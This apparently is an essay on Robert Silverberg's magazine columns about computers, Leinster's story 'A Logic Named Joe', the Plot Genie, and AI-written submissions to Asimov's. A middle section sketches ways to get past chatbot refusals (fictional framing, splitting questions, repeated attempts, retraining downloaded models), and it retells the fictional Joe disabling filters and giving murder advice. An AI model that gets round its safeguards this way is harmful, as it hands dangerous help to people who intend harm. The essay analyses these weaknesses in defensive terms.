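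The column's title plays on Dick's story "The Days of Perky Pat", in which survivors of a nuclear war pass the time with an elaborate doll. Vivienne is more like that doll than like a humanoid. The humanoids need nothing from Underhill and leave him with nothing to do, while Vivienne's sellers presented her as "waiting for your loving care", which gives her owner something to do. People can become dependent on that too, but unlike anyone in Two Rivers, they can stop when they get bored.

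In Silverberg's own 1971 story *Good News From the Vatican*, a robot becomes pope, a job that nobody would call drudgery. The commentary on Robotics Through Science Fiction's page about the story (2018) leaves open whether it is a satire or whether Silverberg was asking in earnest why a gentle robot would make a bad pope, especially given the doctrine that popes are infallible. The story doesn't establish what Silverberg himself would want, but his robot gets the position by a vote of the cardinals, a method the humanoids never tried.

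## Computers that answer questions and write

In "Another Transition" (June 2014), Silverberg recalls that he began looking into computers in 1979 for his financial and business records. The machines available then, such as the Apple II and the Tandy TRS-80, struck him as pretty primitive. He didn't plan to write fiction on one, because he had vowed to stop writing fiction forever, "and actually thought I meant it". He broke the vow and became one of the first science fiction writers to give up the typewriter. He has replaced his computers as seldom as possible, and calls himself "maddeningly, preposterously, insanely retentive" about them.

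Those habits can go together, because someone who wants a machine for a specific job has reason to get one early and little reason to change it while it still does the job. Silverberg judged the internet in the same practical way.

### Google and the logics

In "Borges, Leinster, Google" (April/May 2014), Silverberg praises Google's search engine, which he considers the most important single component of the internet. Without it, he writes, "we might very well drown in our own data". He says he is not praising the corporation, whose expansion he knows people have criticised, and that he owns no Google stock.

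Jorge Luis Borges, the Argentine writer in the column's title, had imagined something like that drowning in "The Library of Babel" (1941). His library holds every possible book of 410 pages. It contains an accurate description of a cure for every disease, along with countless copies that contain a fatal mistake. The librarians cannot tell them apart, so a machine that finds the right page would help them.

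Murray Leinster, the pen name of the American writer Will F. Jenkins, had imagined that machine by 1946. His story "A Logic Named Joe" appeared in the March issue of *Astounding*, a month after the US Army showed the public ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. A logic looks like a television set with a keyboard, and nearly every home has one. It connects to a "tank", a building full of stored facts and recorded programmes, through a circuit that can select any of millions of others. People use logics to make calls, check the weather and look things up.

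Joe is a logic that leaves the factory with a tiny defect, which lets it combine facts from the whole network instead of only fetching them and makes it want to be as useful as it can. It switches off the filters that blocked certain kinds of information, and every logic starts inviting its owner to ask how to do anything. The answers work. A man who has been drinking learns that a dose of shampoo will sober him up. When a man asks how to get rid of his wife, the logic checks whether she is blonde or brunette, then explains how to poison her with green shoe polish in pea soup. It adds that no human experiment had revealed this and that the police are unlikely to suspect him.

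The narrator, who repairs logics for a living, begs a technician to shut down the tank. The technician refuses, because every business depends on it and people have forgotten how to manage without it. Eventually the narrator tracks down Joe, disconnects it and hides it in his cellar.

Silverberg has returned to Leinster several times. SFScope's *Asimov's December issue* (2008) lists his column "A Logic Named Will", and Will was Leinster's real first name. According to Author Wars' *A Logic Named Joe*, he discussed the story in his column "The Man Who Saw the Future" in the September/October 2024 issue. He also discussed a second Leinster story there, according to Author Wars' *Things Pass By*.

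The closest real counterpart to Joe changed between the 2014 column and the 2024 one. In 2014, Google's search engine worked much as the ordinary logics did before Joe, taking a question and finding pages that somebody had already written. Joe, the faulty logic, puts together answers that nobody has written down, which is closer to what a chatbot does. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

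Silverberg's praise of Google also resembles the technician's excuse for leaving the tank on while people look up murder methods. Silverberg calls the search engine "essential to modern life", which is a good reason to admire it, but the technician has the same reason for not shutting off the tank. Real dependence on Google is milder, because it has competitors and a country could survive a week without any of them, though the week would be expensive.

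### Asking a chatbot for poison

Any of the main commercial chatbots in 2026 would almost certainly refuse to tell a man how to poison his wife without getting caught. Leinster's network had filters too, but they were separate from the part that found the answers, so one machine, Joe, could switch them off for everybody. Chatbot companies train the model itself to decline such requests, and some also run a second program that checks the question or the answer, so there is no single switch that would turn off the safeguards.

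But the man can try other wordings. He might say that he is writing a murder mystery, or break the question into innocent-looking parts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of producing a usable answer. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the company closes his account after ten refusals, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. A filter that checks each question separately is therefore much weaker unless the company also tracks repeated attempts by the same person.

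There is a serious case for answering the husband anyway. The facts that would help a poisoner would also help a crime novelist, or a parent whose child has swallowed shoe polish. A chatbot that refused every question about poison would fail those people, and the husband could still borrow a book on toxicology from a public library.

That argument works well for a search engine, because the pages it finds are already public, but badly for Joe, whose recipe isn't in any library. The danger of an answer depends on how much it adds to what the man could have found without help. A chatbot that repeats a textbook adds little. It adds a great deal when it corrects his mistakes or works out a method that no textbook contains, and models are getting better at doing both.

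Leinster's narrator unplugs one machine and the whole network recovers. A company can do much the same with a chatbot that runs on its own computers. But some developers let people download their models and have no way to get those copies back. Anyone with a copy can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

### The plot robot

Joe only answers questions, but Silverberg also wrote two columns in 2011 about a cardboard device that was supposed to help people write. The first, "The Plot Genie", appeared in the March issue of Asimov's Science Fiction. It describes a book that a Los Angeles bookseller gave him in 1973, inscribed with the hope that it would help him sell "a story or something". Its author, Wycliffe A. Hill, wrote screenplays for silent films. He had begun studying plots after the director Cecil B. DeMille turned down one of his stories because it had no plot.

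The device is a wheel inside an envelope with a peephole. The user turns the wheel three times, reads off a number and looks it up in a list. Nine numbers give the nine ingredients of a plot, from the setting and the hero to the crisis and the climax. Hill first sold it as the "Plot Robot". He reported that the name brought much publicity but also resentment from literary people, some of whom disliked the idea of a robot "doing intellectual work". He renamed it the Plot Genie.

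Silverberg tried it out. The wheel gave him a sawmill, the leader of a jazz orchestra and a wizard's daughter, who was both the bandleader's sister and his beloved. Further turns added a dangerous air voyage, revenge against an immortal, a threat of madness and a loved one enslaved by a habit. Silverberg moved the sawmill to Mars, where the water to drive it is scarce, and had the immortal imprison the wizard, who was seeking a spell to produce water. The couple set off by balloon to rescue him, but the bandleader has left his supply of a Martian narcotic at home and breaks down on the way.

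Silverberg supplied nearly everything that makes this a story, including the links between the sawmill and the wizard and between the habit and the madness, which the wheel hadn't connected. He credits his long experience of "making cockeyed plot elements fit together". He chose not to spin the wheel for the climax, because that would make it too easy, and offered readers a choice of endings from Hill's list. His favourite was the one where a character turns out to be impersonating himself.

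With 180 entries in each of nine lists, the wheel could produce 180⁹ outlines, or about 200 quintillion. Hill's customers had the same trouble as Borges's librarians, because the device could supply any number of plots but didn't help them tell the good ones from the bad.

In "More About the Plot Genie", from the April/May 2011 issue of *Asimov's Science Fiction*, Silverberg calls the Plot Genie "a sort of primitive computer" and compares it with an earlier system, *Plotto* (1928). *Plotto*'s author, William Wallace Cook, had also written science fiction, including a 1903 novel in which seven-foot robot slaves called "muglugs" do the work. *Plotto* lets writers pick from its lists, but it offers so many cross-referenced choices that Silverberg thinks most people would get lost. Hill's wheel makes the choices for them, so that "intuitive selection is replaced by mechanistic determination."

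Silverberg thinks the Genie is a goofy way to construct a story, though he grants that it can teach beginners what the parts of a story are. He argues that anyone who can turn such fragments into a real outline could probably have managed without them, and so is already a real writer.

But he also admits that real writers get stuck, and that he once used a similar trick. In September 1982 the magazine *Omni* wanted a new story from him when he had just finished an immense historical novel and had no ideas left. He glanced at two pages of a newspaper and picked out two words at random, "computers" and "angels". From these he wrote "Basileus", about a man who uses his computer to talk to angels. Many anthologies have reprinted it.

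Unlike Hill's wheel, a chatbot fits the elements of a story together, which Silverberg could still treat in 2011 as the mark of a real writer. Each number on the wheel is independent of the others, so the results can place a jazz orchestra at a sawmill. The language model inside a chatbot chooses each word based on all the words before it, so once it has put the hero in a sawmill, it will probably make him a sawyer.

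A chatbot also tends towards the opposite fault from the Genie's. Likely choices are usually familiar ones, so a writer who asks for a plot may get one that is coherent but familiar. Cook believed that a mortal craftsman could do no more than combine old material "into something new and different". If he was right, a critic can't fault a chatbot merely for recombining what other people wrote, but has to show that the results aren't new or different enough.

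### Machine-written stories at *Asimov's*

Silverberg ended his first Plot Genie column by inviting readers to mail the stories they made with the wheel to Sheila Williams, the editor of *Asimov's*. He promised that she would write each reader a personal letter of criticism and buy the best three stories. An editor's footnote explained that he was joking. Twelve years later, people began sending her machine-written stories.

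Williams describes a surge in submissions in "ChatGPT and Me", her editorial for the January/February 2024 issue of *Asimov's Science Fiction*. She normally receives no more than about seven hundred stories a month. She received 712 in December 2022, 899 in January 2023 and 1,088 in February, 55 per cent above the usual level. On 20 February, Neil Clarke, the editor of *Clarkesworld*, temporarily closed his magazine to submissions because of the same surge.

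She found every machine-written story dreadful. She writes that they had no originality, no character development and almost no plot. She had never read an original story by a human that was as badly written or as dull. Many of the senders claimed to be long-time readers, but she concluded that most had never heard of the magazine until they found online advice on making money.

Williams is an expert judge, since she reads all the submissions herself and buys about six a month. But she could judge only the machine-written stories she recognised. If a good one had reached her, she would have counted it as human, so her experience can't show that there weren't any. Her sample also came mostly from people who wanted quick money and took whatever the chatbot gave them. A skilled writer who rejected nine drafts out of ten would have got better stories from the same program. She was also reading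 the output of early versions of ChatGPT, which were far weaker than the models of 2026, and she accepts that the stories might improve.

Her practical complaint would stand even if they did. If each of the nearly 400 extra stories in February took five minutes to reject, she spent more than thirty hours on them. She can't safely leave the job to software, because the detection programs she has tried give conflicting results, which sometimes differ from her own judgment. Clarke rebuilt the submission system to flag suspicious stories, but she still makes the final decision on each.

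The magazine now refuses any story "written, developed or assisted" by such tools. Williams explains that this covers using ChatGPT to generate a plot, a character or a setting, but not using a spellchecker. A writer may take "computers" and "angels" from a newspaper, as Silverberg did, but may not ask a chatbot for two words. That distinction looks arbitrary if only the finished story matters, and no editor could detect the difference. The best defence of the rule is that a chatbot usually produces more than two words, and will readily generate the outline and the ending as well. A complete ban is also easier to understand than a limit on the amount of help.

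Williams also worries about ownership. When she wrote, nobody knew whether the rights to a machine-written story belonged to the person who requested it or to the chatbot's creators, so a contract with the person who submitted it might be worthless. American courts have since leaned towards the view that nobody owns it. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about a picture, that copyright requires a human author.

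Silverberg's column in the same issue as her editorial is titled "I Didn't Write It", which could equally refer to chatbots or to a misattributed book.

### Predictions that come true

Admirers of "A Logic Named Joe" often treat it as a successful forecast. Franson (2001) uses it to rebut published claims, some by well-known science fiction writers, that the genre failed to predict the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The Computer History Museum agrees that Leinster saw further than most, but puts the story among the "lucky guesses". It points out that few writers were trying to predict anything, and that they were mostly telling stories about old themes, such as people's dependence on their tools and the fear of losing control of them.

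Franson is right that one writer foresaw this, but a single story is weak evidence about the genre. The Leinster collection *A Logic Named Joe* also contains "Dear Charles", in which a man travels several centuries forward to steal his own descendant's girlfriend, and nobody counts that as a failed forecast. If people remember the predictions that came true and excuse the rest, some writers will look like prophets through luck alone. Among 1,000 stories that each had a 1 per cent chance of resembling a later invention, about ten would look far-sighted. Leinster deserves credit for more than luck, because he also worked out what would follow from the device. He saw that people would come to depend on the network and that somebody would have to decide which questions it should answer.

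*Science Fiction Predicts the Future*, Silverberg's column for November/December 2025, is about a prediction that came true because an editor arranged it. In 1948 a reader named Richard Hoen sent *Astounding* a joke letter reviewing its November 1949 issue. He ranked the stories, giving their titles and authors. Campbell, the editor, quietly asked those authors to write stories to fit the titles. When the real issue came out, Silverberg, then in high school, found the contents page familiar and remembered the letter from a second-hand copy of the magazine he had bought about six months before.

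In an editorial in that issue, Campbell drew a serious moral from the prank. He argued that when a prophet suggests something desirable and practicable, the idea "has a chance of forcing itself into reality by its very existence". That is more likely when the person who hears the prophecy has the power to carry it out, as Campbell did. There is less evidence that predictions of new technology help bring it about. The Computer History Museum finds it hard to trace inventions directly to science fiction, and much easier to find people whose love of science began with it.

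Campbell couldn't reproduce the whole imaginary issue. Hoen's favourite story in it was by Don A. Stuart, the pen name Campbell had used before he gave up writing fiction, and Campbell wouldn't go back to it. Once Hoen had read the real stories, he gave first place to Theodore Sturgeon's and said that his original letter had done it an injustice.
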